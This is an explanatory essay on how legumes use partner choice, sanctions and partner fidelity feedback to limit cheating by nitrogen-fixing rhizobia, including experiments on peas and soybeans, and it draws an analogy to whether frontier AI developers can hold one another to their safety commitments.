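# Partner choice and sanctions in mutualisms, and whether AI developers can hold one another to safety commitments

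## Mutualism, cheating and the safety promises of AI developers

A mutualism is an interaction between two species in which both gain on average. Land plants give carbon compounds to fungi on their roots and receive phosphate, and aphids rely on bacteria inside their bodies for amino acids they cannot easily get elsewhere. Mutualisms are common in nature but precarious, because a partner can often gain more by taking what the other supplies and giving less in return. Biologists have spent decades working out why so many last anyway.

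The companies that build the most capable AI systems face a similar problem. They have promised to test their models, add safeguards and, in some circumstances, pause, and each could save time by doing less than it promised. Could the controls that limit cheating in nature also work among these companies? Answering this requires some biology, mostly about peas, soybeans and the bacteria in their roots.

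### Carbon for nitrogen

Plants need nitrogen to make proteins. The air is mostly nitrogen gas, but plants cannot use it in that form, and a shortage of usable nitrogen often limits their growth. Legumes, such as peas, beans, clover and alfalfa, get around this shortage by housing soil bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, which are small swellings on their roots. The rhizobia turn nitrogen gas from the air into ammonia. Biologists call this nitrogen fixation.

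The partnership begins when the root releases compounds called flavonoids and compatible rhizobia respond with signal molecules. A root hair then curls around the bacteria and traps them. The bacteria move into the root while root cells divide to form the nodule. Inside the nodule, many of the bacteria change into bacteroids, the specialised form that fixes nitrogen. The plant sends sugar down from its leaves, converts it into malate and other small acids, and feeds these to the bacteroids. The bacteroids release ammonium, which the surrounding plant cells build into amino acids.

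According to *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* (Lepetit and Brouquisse, 2023), nodules make up a small part of a legume's mass but can consume more than 25% of the products of photosynthesis. Fixing a gram of nitrogen takes between 1.4 and 12 grams of carbon, depending on the species, its stage of growth and the conditions. When the soil holds enough mineral nitrogen, the plant stops forming nodules and breaks down the ones it has.

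The bacteria benefit by reproducing inside the plant. A single cell that enters a root can leave many millions of descendants within a few weeks (Chen, Raisin and colleagues, 2025, *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*), and some of these return to the soil when the nodule ages and decays. Reproduction in nodules is extensive enough to dominate the bacteria's evolution. Denison and Muller (2022), in *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes*, cite an estimate that more than 99% of the rhizobia in a soybean field are inside nodules at a given time, and a finding that decaying soybean nodules can raise the population in the soil up to 200-fold.

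### Why fix nitrogen at all?

Rhizobia in a nodule can burn carbon from the plant to fix nitrogen, which feeds the plant, or put it into their own growth and reserves. One reserve, a fatty polymer called PHB, can make up half or more of a cell's mass. Denison and a colleague have estimated that this much PHB could keep a sufficiently dormant cell alive in the soil for years. Making PHB reduces the nitrogen the plant gets for its carbon. When researchers disabled PHB production in one strain, the altered bacteria fixed more nitrogen for the carbon they respired.

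A strain is a genetic line within a species, and its fitness is roughly the number of descendants it leaves. Biologists call a strain a cheater if it takes the benefits of cooperation, supplies less than other strains do, and gains fitness by doing so. The term doesn't imply intention, but it does require the gain in fitness. A strain that fixes little nitrogen because of a damaged gene, and reproduces no better as a result, is a poor partner but not a cheater. Cheating is also judged relative to other strains. Denison and Muller note that a strain can fix enough nitrogen to make up for the carbon it receives and still harm the plant by occupying a nodule that a better strain would otherwise have filled.

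Several features of the partnership make cheating easy. The root admits bacteria based on their chemical signals, before they have fixed any nitrogen, so a strain that fixes none may still compete well for a place. Underwood and Poole (2026) stress this delay between entry and nitrogen fixation in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*. Rhizobia also evolve faster than their hosts. They can divide every few hours, while most of their hosts reproduce about once a year, so mutations that weaken fixation have many chances to arise and spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Nitrogen Fixation in the Legume–Rhizobia Symbiosis* describes rhizobia that colonise legumes without fixing nitrogen as ubiquitous.

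All of this would be less of a puzzle if each plant hosted a single strain, but plants in the field host several at once. Nitrogen fixation then becomes what economists call a public good, because a strain uses its own resources to fix nitrogen while every strain on the plant shares the benefit, including those that fix none. Fixed nitrogen makes the plant grow, and a bigger plant has more carbon to send to its roots. If the plant spreads that carbon evenly over its nodules, the strain that fixed the nitrogen gets no more carbon than its neighbours.

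As an invented example, suppose ten strains hold equal numbers of nodules on one plant. One strain spends an extra unit of carbon on fixing nitrogen, and the plant grows better and returns three units, shared equally among its nodules, so each strain gets 0.3. The strain that spent the unit ends up 0.7 units worse off, while the other nine gain 0.3 each without spending anything extra. If all ten spend the unit, each gets three back and ends up two units ahead. But whatever the other nine do, any one strain is 0.7 units better off if it doesn't spend the extra unit.

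Natural selection favours whichever strain leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and here that is the strain that provides less service to its host. The expected result is a "tragedy of the commons", in which each party gains by taking more than it gives, and together they ruin the resource they all depend on. In *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues asked why bacteria should provide a costly service to a host when the service also benefits competitors on the same host.

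West, Kiers and colleagues (2002) modelled the problem mathematically in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*. With one strain per plant, strains that invested more in nitrogen fixation did better, because the extra plant growth benefited them and not their rivals on other plants. With realistic numbers of strains per plant, a strain that invested anything had lower predicted fitness than a free-rider that invested nothing. Rhizobia have fixed nitrogen for tens of millions of years, so the simple model must leave something out.

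### Why kinship does not help

Within a single species, biologists would look first to kinship to explain cooperation. An individual can pass on its genes by having offspring, or by helping relatives, who carry many of the same genes, have more offspring. The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton put this idea into mathematical form in the 1960s. It explains why parents and siblings help one another and why the cells in a body cooperate. Almost all of those cells carry the same genes, so a skin cell that leaves no descendants still helps pass on its genes by keeping the body alive.

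The same reasoning covers many cases of cooperation among bacteria. Bacteria multiply by division, so a cell's neighbours are often its close relatives, and a useful substance it secretes mostly reaches cells that also make it. *Genes for cooperation are not more likely to be carried by plasmids* reviews experiments in which several species kept producing public goods when grown among close relatives and lost the trait when relatedness was low.

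A pea and a rhizobium have no such tie. If a gene makes a bacterium feed the pea, the pea's additional seeds carry no copies of that gene. Charles Darwin thought that the discovery of altruism between species would annihilate his theory of natural selection. Wyatt, West and Gardner (2013), in *Can natural selection favour altruism between species?*, tested this claim with a model of two species living side by side. Indiscriminate help from one species to the other could spread in their model, but they could always interpret this as altruism within the helper's own species. They concluded that Darwin was right about traits whose benefits go exclusively to another species. Help for the partner has to benefit the helper or its kin in some way.

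West and colleagues examined in their models whether the payoff could reach a strain's relatives outside the nodule, and argued against it. The possible route was that a well-fed plant might leak more food from its roots, and sister cells in the nearby soil might live on it.

Inside the nodule, kinship among the bacteria can work against the plant. In peas and some other legumes, the bacteroids can never return to free-living life. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) call this change terminal in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*. Only the undifferentiated bacteria beside the bacteroids, usually members of the same clone, can leave descendants. A bacteroid's genes therefore benefit from anything that feeds those clonemates, even if it harms the plant. In some strains, the bacteroids feed them by using the plant's resources to make rhizopines, compounds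 that the plant presumably cannot intercept. Denison and Muller report that about 12% of 332 strains from legumes of this type could break down rhizopines for food.

Two other ways of tying partners together also fall short. The first is reciprocity, the rule of helping those who have helped before, which is the standard account of cooperation between unrelated individuals. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019), drawing on the theorist Steven Frank, explains that reciprocity requires partners to recognise one another and remember past dealings, and that population mixing undermines it. Soil bacteria meet these conditions poorly.

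The second is inheritance. Symbionts that pass directly from a host to its offspring prosper only if the host reproduces, so their interests come close to the host's. Rhizobia reach each new plant through the soil rather than in seeds, and several strains share each plant. Denison and Kiers (2004), in *Why are most rhizobia beneficial to their plant hosts, rather than parasitic?*, argue that these conditions should favour bacteria that invest in their own reproduction, much as similar conditions may favour virulence in a disease. Even symbionts that do travel in seeds can harm their host when several strains compete for a place in them.

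The legume mutualism therefore needs a mechanism that makes what a strain receives depend on what it supplies. Biologists have proposed three: partner choice, sanctions and partner fidelity feedback.

### The same problem among AI developers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level available. Many have made safety commitments, which are promises, legally binding or not, about testing, safeguards, disclosure or delay. A typical commitment is to test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping people build weapons, before releasing it, and to hold it back if the safeguards are inadequate.

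Keeping such promises takes time. Tests postpone a release, engineers who work on safeguards can't do other work, and a pause lets rivals catch up or pull ahead. Much of the benefit goes to others. If one developer's care prevents a serious accident, its competitors also keep the public's trust and avoid the rules that a frightened legislature might have passed. A developer that does less than it promised saves the time and still gets most of the shared benefit, as long as the others keep their word. The incentive to cheat may be weaker than in the example of the ten strains, because some of the benefit is private. Customers may prefer a safer model, and a company whose own product causes harm will bear part of the damage. The size of that private share matters a great deal and may differ from one commitment to the next.

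Common ownership would remove the problem, for the same reason that a strain with a plant to itself benefits from fixing nitrogen. An owner of all the frontier developers would gain nothing if one got ahead by neglecting its tests, since the owner would also bear the others' losses. No such owner exists, and competing companies have no equivalent of kinship.

AI developers have a common organisation, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its board consists of representatives from its member firms. The FMF works on best practices and standards, supports safety research and helps companies, governments and researchers share information about the risks of the most advanced models.

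The comparison between legumes and AI developers is limited to incentives, meaning who provides the common benefit, who receives it, and whether a party that contributes less also receives less. Companies can foresee consequences, sign contracts and change course within a week, while a strain of bacteria changes through mutation and selection. The comparison is also incomplete because a legume controls the carbon that every strain on its roots needs, whereas the FMF consists of the competitors themselves. The question is whether those competitors can use membership rules, the threat of exclusion and tests of one another's models to make a developer worse off for breaking its safety commitments, or whether that takes an outside enforcer, such as a regulator, insurer or supplier, that can withhold something every developer needs.

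## Partner choice, sanctions and partner fidelity feedback defined

The return a strain of rhizobia gets from its host plant can depend on the nitrogen it supplies through three mechanisms. In partner choice, the plant admits good strains to its roots more readily than poor ones. In a sanction, the plant admits a strain but later sends less carbon to its nodules because they supply little nitrogen. In partner fidelity feedback, the return depends on the plant's growth, without any such adjustment. A well-fed plant sends extra carbon to its roots, and part of it reaches the strain that fixed the nitrogen. A strain that fixes little receives less carbon because the plant grows poorly.

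Partner choice, sanctions and partner fidelity feedback can all act on the same plant, but they have different requirements. Partner choice requires some way to tell good partners from bad before they have done anything. Sanctions require a way to find out how a partner is performing, and something to withhold from it. Feedback requires partners to stay together long enough to receive the return, and to share it with few others. Biologists disagree on how to define the three, and some of these disagreements are about terminology.

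### Where the terms come from

James Bull and William Rice first distinguished partner fidelity from partner choice in 1991, when they compared ways in which cooperation could last between unrelated partners. In partner fidelity, the same two individuals stay together through a long series of exchanges, so each is eventually affected by how it treats the other. In partner choice, an individual has several potential partners and favours the cooperative ones. Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues (2011), in *Let the Right One In*, quote Bull and Rice's definition of partner choice, in which individuals "differentially reward cooperative vs. uncooperative partners in advance of any possible exploitation". A plant that admits a bacterial strain and later starves it for fixing too little nitrogen has not exercised partner choice in this sense, because it responds only after the strain has had a chance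 to exploit it.

In 1994 and 1995, Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein introduced the idea of a biological market, in which individuals compete for partners. Many models of cooperation had paired two individuals and asked whether each would keep helping the other. Noë and Hammerstein pointed out that real partners can often go elsewhere. In a biological market, two classes of trader exchange things that each cannot easily get alone, such as food for protection. Members of one class compete for partners by offering more, and the rate of exchange depends on supply and demand. A trader that offers too little loses its partner to a better offer, so nobody needs to punish it.

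Some Central American acacias work this way. Ants live in the trees, and some defend the leaves. Archetti and colleagues describe two acacia species that provide plentiful food and housing, where mutualistic ants occupy at least 95% of the trees. Two other species in the region provide much less food and half the housing, and ants that give no protection occupy 40–60% of them. The trees that provide more don't need to recognise protective ants. When protecting and non-protecting queens settle in different parts of one of these trees, the protected part grows faster, and the ants there build a colony large enough to kill off their rivals.

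Ford Denison proposed in 2000 that legumes apply sanctions to their rhizobia, and West and colleagues, including Denison, modelled the idea two years later. When many strains shared a plant, the better plant growth that came from fixing nitrogen did not benefit a strain enough to favour much fixation. Their models favoured an appreciable amount only when plants sent more resources to the nodules that fixed more nitrogen, or kept those nodules alive for longer. Sanctions must also benefit the plant that applies them, since a plant gains no evolutionary advantage by improving bacteria for other plants to use. A companion model by West and colleagues showed that they do, because carbon sent to a better nodule yields more nitrogen.

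In 2004 Joel Sachs, Bull and two colleagues surveyed the theory of cooperation and described partner fidelity feedback under its present name. As Archetti and colleagues note, they also broadened partner choice to cover sanctions and other mechanisms that monitor a symbiont and reward or punish it. The broader usage survives in *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* (Walker, Lagunas and Gifford, 2020), which describes selectivity that begins with chemical signals between root and bacteria and continues after nodules have formed. Under Bull and Rice's definition, only the early part of this selectivity counts as partner choice.

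In 2006, Kevin Foster and Tom Wenseleers built a general model of mutualism and derived three conditions that favour cooperation between species: a large benefit relative to cost, close relatedness among the members of a species that share a partner, and high fidelity between the partners. Cooperators benefit in part through partner choice and partner fidelity feedback, which both depend on how the partner responds. They can also benefit if cooperative members of the two species tend to live beside each other, so that genes for helping become linked across the species. Foster and Wenseleers concluded that the partner's response matters more than this linkage.

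### What each mechanism requires

A worked example with invented numbers shows how the conditions differ. All amounts are in the same units of fitness.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost to a strain of fixing nitrogen | 1 |
| B | Benefit that one fixing strain gives the plant | 10 |
| r | Share of B that the plant returns to its nodules as extra carbon | 0.5 |
| n | Number of strains on the plant, each with the same number of nodules | 10 or 4 |
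| V | Basic return that each strain gets, apart from the extra carbon | 4 |
| σ | Fraction of V that a sanction removes | 0.5 |
| q | Probability that the plant detects a strain that does not fix | 0.5 |

Take feedback alone. When one strain fixes nitrogen, the plant returns rB = 5 units to its nodules, and the n strains split them. The strain's own share is rB/n, so fixing pays only if

rB/n > c.

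With ten strains, the share is 0.5, less than the cost of 1, so a strain does better by not fixing. With four strains, the share is 1.25, so it does better by fixing. The threshold is five strains, where the share equals the cost and a strain does equally well either way.

A strain with the plant to itself would get all 5 units back. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* covers a similar case, in which a plant trades with a root fungus and one-to-one feedback alone could keep the mutualism stable. That result is good evidence that feedback can suffice for a pair, but it doesn't apply to a plant with ten strains.

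*Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* gives a more general version of the feedback term. A symbiont's return from its host is Rbx + (1 − R)b̄x, where b is the symbiont's own level of cooperation, b̄ is the average level, x is the strength of the benefit to the host, and R is the relatedness among the symbionts. Only Rbx depends on the symbiont's own cooperation. With n equally common, unrelated strains, R is 1/n, so the weight on a strain's own contribution shrinks as n grows, as in the worked example.

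Now add a sanction. A strain that stops fixing saves 1 unit. It loses its share of the extra carbon, and it also runs a risk q of losing a fraction σ of its basic return. Fixing pays if

qσV + rB/n > c.

The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, which only equals the cost. With ten strains, the weak feedback adds 0.5 and brings the left side to 1.5, so fixing is favored, although feedback alone was not enough. Only the product of detection and severity matters, so an increase in one can offset a decrease in the other. With ten strains, a plant that halves the return must detect more than one cheater in four, while a plant that removes the whole return must detect more than one in eight.

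A strain gains less by fixing if the plant sometimes penalises fixers by mistake. If the plant cuts a fixing strain's return with probability e, the condition becomes (q − e)σV + rB/n > c. With ten strains and the values in the table, the sanction works only while e is below 0.25. If the plant penalised fixers as often as cheaters, only the feedback would favour fixing.

Partner choice changes a strain's odds of entering a root. Leaving the extra carbon aside, a cheater that gets in earns V = 4, and a fixer earns V − c = 3. Fixing is the better strategy if the plant admits cheaters less than (V − c)/V = 75% as often as fixers. If a fixing strain gets into 80 of every 100 roots it meets, a cheater must get into fewer than 60 for fixing to do better. This assumes that a strain left outside gets nothing. If life in the soil is worth 1 unit, a fixer gains 2 units by entering and a cheater gains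 3, so plants must be choosier and admit cheaters less than two thirds as often as fixers.

### Choosing partners that have no record

A root meets bacteria before they have fixed any nitrogen for it, so it cannot judge them by their performance. Archetti and colleagues compare this to hiring. An employer cannot see applicants' ability, which economists therefore call a hidden characteristic. An employee's unobserved effort after hiring is a hidden action. Archetti and colleagues would reserve the term partner choice for problems of hidden characteristics.

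Economics has two standard solutions to these problems. In signalling, applicants move first by acquiring a hard-to-get mark of quality, such as a demanding qualification, and the employer then chooses among them. In screening, the employer moves first and sets terms that only good applicants find worth accepting. The employer doesn't need to identify the good applicants, because the poor ones stay away.

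In the simplest screening game that Archetti and colleagues analyse, the result depends on whether the host commits itself before its possible symbionts decide. If they all decide at the same time, the host does best to demand nothing, and every symbiont enters. If the host commits itself first, it does best to impose a cost of entry, and only good symbionts enter.

Invented values for their fuller model show how the terms separate good symbionts from bad ones. Suppose the host gains 4 for each unit of effort a symbiont supplies. An effort of e lowers a good symbiont's payoff by e² and a bad one's by 2e², and living free gives either kind a payoff of 1. The host's best single offer is a reward of 5 for 2 units of effort. A good symbiont would net 5 − 4 = 1, the same as living free, so the smallest extra reward brings it in. A bad one would net 5 − 8 = −3, so it stays out. A host that can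 use both kinds may offer two sets of terms, but it must then give good symbionts more than they would get living free, or they will take the easier terms meant for bad ones.

Their leading biological example is the bobtail squid, which houses glowing bacteria in a light organ. The light may hide the squid's shadow from animals below. Producing the light takes about 20% of a bacterium's metabolic potential, and dark mutants grow faster in the laboratory. Yet only glowing strains are found in the organ, and the squid shows no sign that it can identify and punish dark ones.

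Archetti and colleagues attribute the pattern to chemistry. The organ is rich in enzymes that use oxygen to make toxic compounds. Luciferase, the bacterial enzyme that produces light, uses up the oxygen, so glowing protects the bacteria. Mutants that cannot induce normal light are three to four times worse at colonising the squid. The evolutionary part of the explanation was untested when they wrote, and they suggested letting bacteria evolve with squid that do not make the toxins to see whether dark strains would invade. They also acknowledged that a dark bacterium could benefit when glowing neighbours remove oxygen, so good screening reduces the incentive to cheat after entry but does not eliminate it.

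The squid's entry test works because passing it and providing the service depend on the same reaction. Legumes have several entry tests, but the best-understood ones lack this link. Walker and colleagues describe how a legume's flavonoids switch on signalling genes in only some rhizobia, and the root's receptors then respond to only some of the resulting signals. Some flavonoids also poison bacteria that lack resistance. These steps keep out many strains that could never form a working partnership. However, when researchers moved signalling genes from one species of rhizobia into another, the recipients formed nodules on the donor's host but fixed no nitrogen.

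*Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* reports a direct test on peas, in which the researchers disabled nitrogen fixation in one strain without changing its other genes, as a natural mutation might. The peas could not tell the mutant from the original before nodules formed, and they formed nodules with both. Partner choice in Bull and Rice's sense therefore gives peas no protection against this kind of cheater. Some other legumes may do better, particularly where strains that fix nitrogen poorly also happen to produce a different chemical signal.

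### Does a sanction have to be a punishment?

West and colleagues counted as a sanction any rule by which a plant sends less to nodules that fix less nitrogen. In *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (2010), the economist Glen Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues treated host and symbiont as employer and employee. They defined sanctions more narrowly, and a dispute followed.

In the ordinary course of business, an employer may close a lazy worker's post because the work no longer earns enough to cover the wage. An employer may also threaten to dismiss anyone who slacks, even when a dismissal would cost the firm more than keeping the worker. This threat is hard to believe because the employer would be better off relenting when the time came. Economists say it needs commitment, meaning something that binds the employer to carry it out.

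Weyl and colleagues used "host sanctions" only for costly punishment that hosts evolved to discipline cheaters. They classed responses that simply serve the host's own growth as "partner fidelity feedback". On this view, a biologist at the University of Toronto told the Harvard Gazette (2010), a plant responds to a cheating symbiont as it would to infertile soil, and to a good one as it would to a patch of sunlight. Their paper, first titled *Are Mutualisms Maintained by Host Sanctions or Partner Fidelity Feedback?*, favored feedback. In their model of joint evolution, costly punishment was unlikely to arise where it did not already exist. They also judged that published data on legumes and on yuccas, whose flowers feed the young of the moths that pollinate them, fitted feedback and not sanctions.

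In a 2011 letter, Toby Kiers and three colleagues objected that many hosts have several symbionts at once, that Weyl's team had misdescribed the biology of legumes, and that the host's response was only an efficient way of distributing resources, which affected the symbionts as a side effect. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) accepted that last description in *Reply to Kiers et al*. They wrote that they had made the same argument themselves and called the result feedback, while Kiers's group called it a sanction. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) likewise described plant sanctions as selective allocation to the tissues and symbionts that help the host most, which lowers the fitness of uncooperative symbionts as a by-product.

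The contract argument is a good reason to doubt that plants give up some of their own fitness merely to discipline bacteria, but a poor one to doubt sanctions as West and colleagues modelled them, because those sanctions benefited the plant from the start. The two sides still disagreed about what data could show. Weyl and colleagues pointed out that both theories predict harm to cheaters, so finding that cheaters do badly cannot show which theory is right. Even the best-known experiment, in which Kiers's group stopped rhizobia on soybeans from fixing nitrogen by removing nitrogen gas from the air around them, relies on the assumption that plants cannot sense the gas. If they can, the result might only show how a plant responds to air that is low in nitrogen.

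More recent work can be read either way. Underwood and Poole found that peas compare nodules across the whole root system when penalising them, and that the response depends on how many nodules a weaker strain holds. Efficient allocation of carbon would look the same, since a nodule is worth keeping only if the same carbon would not yield more nitrogen elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report that barrel medic, a small relative of alfalfa, suppresses symbiotic functions and switches on defences in response to cheaters. Defences go beyond a cut in supplies, but plants need them against disease anyway, so they need not have evolved to police rhizobia.

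The dispute matters for companies because it affects whether a threatened penalty is credible. A company needs no special resolve to stop dealing with an unreliable partner when the partnership no longer benefits it. But if the company would lose more by imposing a penalty than it would recover, the partner has reason to doubt that the penalty will ever come. For both kinds of penalty, a sanction is most usefully defined as a cut in benefits aimed at one partner because that partner performed poorly, regardless of motive or evolutionary origin. Whether the cut also benefits the party making it is a separate question, and the answer largely determines how far anyone can rely on the sanction.

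### Borderline cases

The two camps disagree about how to classify a plant that drops any weak root, whatever weakened it. Weyl and colleagues note that plants commonly cut back shoots, flowers and roots after damage or shortage, and they class this as feedback. By the definition above, it is a sanction when a strain's poor fixation weakened the root, because the loss then falls on that strain and not on strains elsewhere on the plant. Drought or insects can also weaken a root, and then the plant drops a good strain. These mistakes are counted in e in the worked example. Dropping weak roots discourages cheating only if roots that house cheaters weaken more often than others.

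Feedback and sanctions are also harder to distinguish when two strains share a nodule. If the host cuts supplies to the whole nodule, the better strain is penalized along with the cheater, while any reward the better strain brings in also benefits the cheater. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge this problem for any response that acts on whole modules, meaning parts of the host that it can cut off separately.

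Researchers have also disagreed about where partner choice ends and partner fidelity feedback begins. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* proposes that a mechanism counts as partner choice only if it allows cooperators to direct their help to other cooperators instead of to cheaters. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* adds a practical test. Partner choice depends on an active mechanism, so a mutation or a drug should be able to disrupt it. Its example of partner choice is a reef fish that recognises and avoids cleaner fish that bite healthy tissue instead of removing parasites.

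When a client fish avoids a cleaner that has bitten it, the avoidance is hard to classify because it both penalises the cleaner and affects whom the client visits next. It is partner choice if each visit is a new relationship, and a sanction if the visits form one long relationship that the client ends by leaving. The cleaner loses the same meals either way. Expelling a member from an association likewise both penalises a breach and decides who may belong.

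The shutdown of nodules in nitrogen-rich soil is a clearer case. The plant begins to cut off the bacteria while they are still fixing nitrogen. Weyl and colleagues regard this as essential evidence for their view, because the plant responds to the nodule's value to it, not to the bacteria's behavior. The shutdown is not a sanction, since poor performance did not cause it. A strain that had fixed well would lose its nodule along with the rest, so the shutdown does not favor strains that fix more.

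## How legumes penalise rhizobia that fix little nitrogen

Strains of rhizobia that fix different amounts of nitrogen usually differ in other ways too, so comparing wild strains cannot show whether a plant penalises poor performance. A strain that leaves few descendants may simply grow slowly. To avoid this problem, researchers can change the air around the roots to stop a good strain from fixing nitrogen, or damage the fixation genes in one strain and compare the altered bacteria with the originals.

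### Argon in place of nitrogen

In 2003, Kiers and colleagues took the first approach with soybeans. They replaced the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which let the bacteria respire but left them no nitrogen to fix. The bacteria in both treatments were the same, normally cooperative strain, so genetic differences could not explain any difference in reproduction.

The team ran the test on whole plants, on half root systems and on single nodules. When all of a plant's roots are in argon, partner fidelity feedback alone would be enough to harm its bacteria. The smaller-scale tests are more informative. Two halves of one root system draw on the same leaves, so a shortage of carbon in the whole plant cannot explain why bacteria in one half do worse than those in the other.

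Across the experiments, rhizobia that could not fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could. Nodules that fixed nitrogen also grew more, according to UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria*.

Kiers's team also monitored the nodules without cutting them open and found signs that the plant may penalise them by reducing their oxygen supply. Bacteroids need oxygen to burn the carbon they receive, but oxygen damages nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. A nodule therefore lets oxygen in slowly, and the protein leghaemoglobin carries it to the bacteria. If the plant lets in less oxygen, the bacteria can burn less carbon, including carbon they already hold.

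*Measured sanctions* (Kiers, Rousseau and Denison, 2006) reported that soybeans detect differences in how much their rhizobia cooperate and punish them accordingly. A conference abstract from the following year, *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, reports that intermediate rates of fixation in soybean brought partial sanctions. A graded penalty leaves less room for cheating than an all-or-nothing one, under which a strain could reduce its effort to just above the threshold and lose nothing.

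### A penalty that depends on the alternatives

In peas, the graded penalty depends on which other strains share the plant, not on a fixed standard such as a set amount of nitrogen per nodule. Westhoek and colleagues at Oxford showed in 2021 that peas penalise a strain that fixes an intermediate amount of nitrogen when the plant also hosts one that fixes more, but not when the other strain fixes less. Underwood and colleagues call this conditional sanctioning, and in 2026 they examined how it affects the bacteria.

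The experiments used three versions of one strain. The first was the original, which fixed nitrogen well. The second had a broken nitrogenase gene and fixed none. The third had a weakened genetic switch for fixation and fixed about 30% as much as the original. The three were genetically identical apart from these changes and their red or green fluorescent tags. Weyl's team had objected that plants in the argon experiments might sense the missing nitrogen gas itself. That objection doesn't apply here, because all the roots grew in ordinary air.

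The researchers grew peas without nitrogen fertiliser and gave each plant two of the three versions in equal numbers. After 28 days they picked the five largest nodules of each type from each of 17 plants, crushed them and passed the contents through a flow cytometer, which counts cells one at a time and records their size and colour.

Nodules with the middling strain held about 4.3 million fewer bacteroids when its companion was the good strain than when it was the non-fixer. The undifferentiated bacteria, the ones that can leave descendants, were also smaller, a known effect of starvation, but their number had not changed. Nodules with the good strain looked much the same whichever companion it had.

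The middling strain carried a green tag beside the good strain and a red tag beside the non-fixer, so part of the gap could arise because the machine detects one colour better than the other. The researchers had checked that the tags did not significantly change how many nodules the good strain won or how much nitrogen it fixed, but that check did not test whether the machine counted both colours equally well. More reassuringly, Underwood and Poole found the same pattern when they kept a single tag on the middling strain and measured nodule size.

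### How a pea compares its nodules

Underwood and Poole measured the area of the five largest nodules of each strain on each plant, which earlier work had shown to agree with direct measurements of carbon supply. They tested three ways a strain that fixes little nitrogen might escape sanctions.

Their first test varied how common the middling strain was. They mixed the good and middling strains in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1, keeping the total number of bacteria the same. The middling strain's nodules grew larger as its share of the nodules rose, and that share accounted for 73% of the variation in their size. When the middling strain dominated the roots, its nodules were almost as large as the good strain's. The size of the good strain's nodules did not depend on how common they were.

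Underwood and Poole argue that a pea with few good nodules cannot get all the nitrogen it needs from them, so it has to keep feeding the poor ones. The worked example given earlier treated σ, the fraction of its basic return that a cheater loses, as constant, but in peas σ falls as the cheater's share of the nodules rises.

Next, they tested whether a poor strain could escape the penalty by growing far from better ones. They cut off the tip of the main root, let side roots grow, and trained half of them into each of two pots. Some plants had a different strain in each pot, and others had both strains in both pots. The good strain's nodules were larger either way, and the average gap in size hardly changed (3.42 with the strains apart, 3.28 with them mixed). A poor strain gains nothing by having equally poor neighbours, because the plant compares nodules across its whole root system.

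The last experiment tested how small a difference in nitrogen fixation peas can respond to. The researchers added a strain that fixed 67% as much nitrogen as the good one. They measured the middling strain at 43%, not the 30% given in the other paper, so its exact rate is uncertain.

| Strain measured | Companion strain | Nodule size, compared with the strain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 67% fixer | Good strain | Smaller |
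| 67% fixer | 43% fixer | No significant difference |
| 43% fixer | Good strain | Smaller |
| 43% fixer | 67% fixer | Smaller |
| Good strain | Either of the others | No significant difference |

The 67% strain did worse beside a better strain but not beside a worse one, as a relative standard predicts. So peas can respond to a gap of about a quarter to a third of the best strain's output. Underwood and Poole caution that this does not show how peas respond to smaller gaps, so a strain that fixes 90% as much nitrogen as its best neighbour might escape sanctions.

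The comparison could work in at least two ways. The plant might compare the ammonia output of its nodules directly. Or it might cut off any nodule whose output falls below a threshold that varies with the plant's overall supply of carbon and nitrogen. The threshold would then be higher in a plant with better nodules. Both versions fit the split-root results, since the plant's overall nitrogen supply is the same for the roots in both pots.

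Underwood and Poole also consider a simpler explanation, that carbon flows to whichever nodules use the most energy, and fixing nitrogen uses a lot. They reject it partly because such a plant would also reward a strain that spent its energy on its own reproduction, and partly because it conflicts with earlier experiments. The first reason shows that such a system would be bad for the plant, but peas could still have it, so the rejection depends on the earlier experiments.

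### What the plant withholds, and when

The penalty unfolds over several weeks. Underwood and colleagues worked out its course in peas from their own microscopy and the Oxford group's earlier experiments. In the table below, the first row comes from a comparison of fixing and non-fixing strains, and the rows for days 35 and 42 come from the middling strain beside a good one.

| Days after inoculation | Change in penalised nodules |
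|---|---|
| 16 | Nodules are smaller and rounder |
| 28 | Carbon supply is lower, bacteroids are fewer and undifferentiated bacteria are smaller |
| 35 | Infected plant cells lose their round shape, and the infected region shrinks back from the nodule's edge |
| 42 | Few round cells remain, though by now unpenalised nodules are ageing too |
| 56 | The number of living undifferentiated bacteria has collapsed |

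Chen and colleagues note that carbon supply to penalised pea nodules dropped before the nodules differed in size. The bacteria lose descendants, which is what matters for their evolution, only at the end of the process. At 28 days, nodules with the non-fixing strain held more undifferentiated bacteria than those with the fixing strain, possibly because the survivors were feeding on dying bacteroids. The penalty would therefore harm a strain much less if its nodules broke down early.

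Middling strains also lose less than non-fixers. Their nodules kept more bacteroids even when penalised. Underwood and colleagues suggest that this is because the plant penalises non-fixing nodules at the earliest opportunity but supports middling ones until it has better nodules to compare them with.

Chen and colleagues investigated how barrel medic imposes the penalty. They interfered with the exchange between plant and rhizobia by using bacteria with a disabled nitrogenase gene, replacing nitrogen in the air with argon, or giving the plants plenty of nitrogen fertiliser. They then measured the small molecules and proteins in the nodules. Using both mutants and argon helped rule out side effects, since the mutation and the gas are unlikely to have the same ones.

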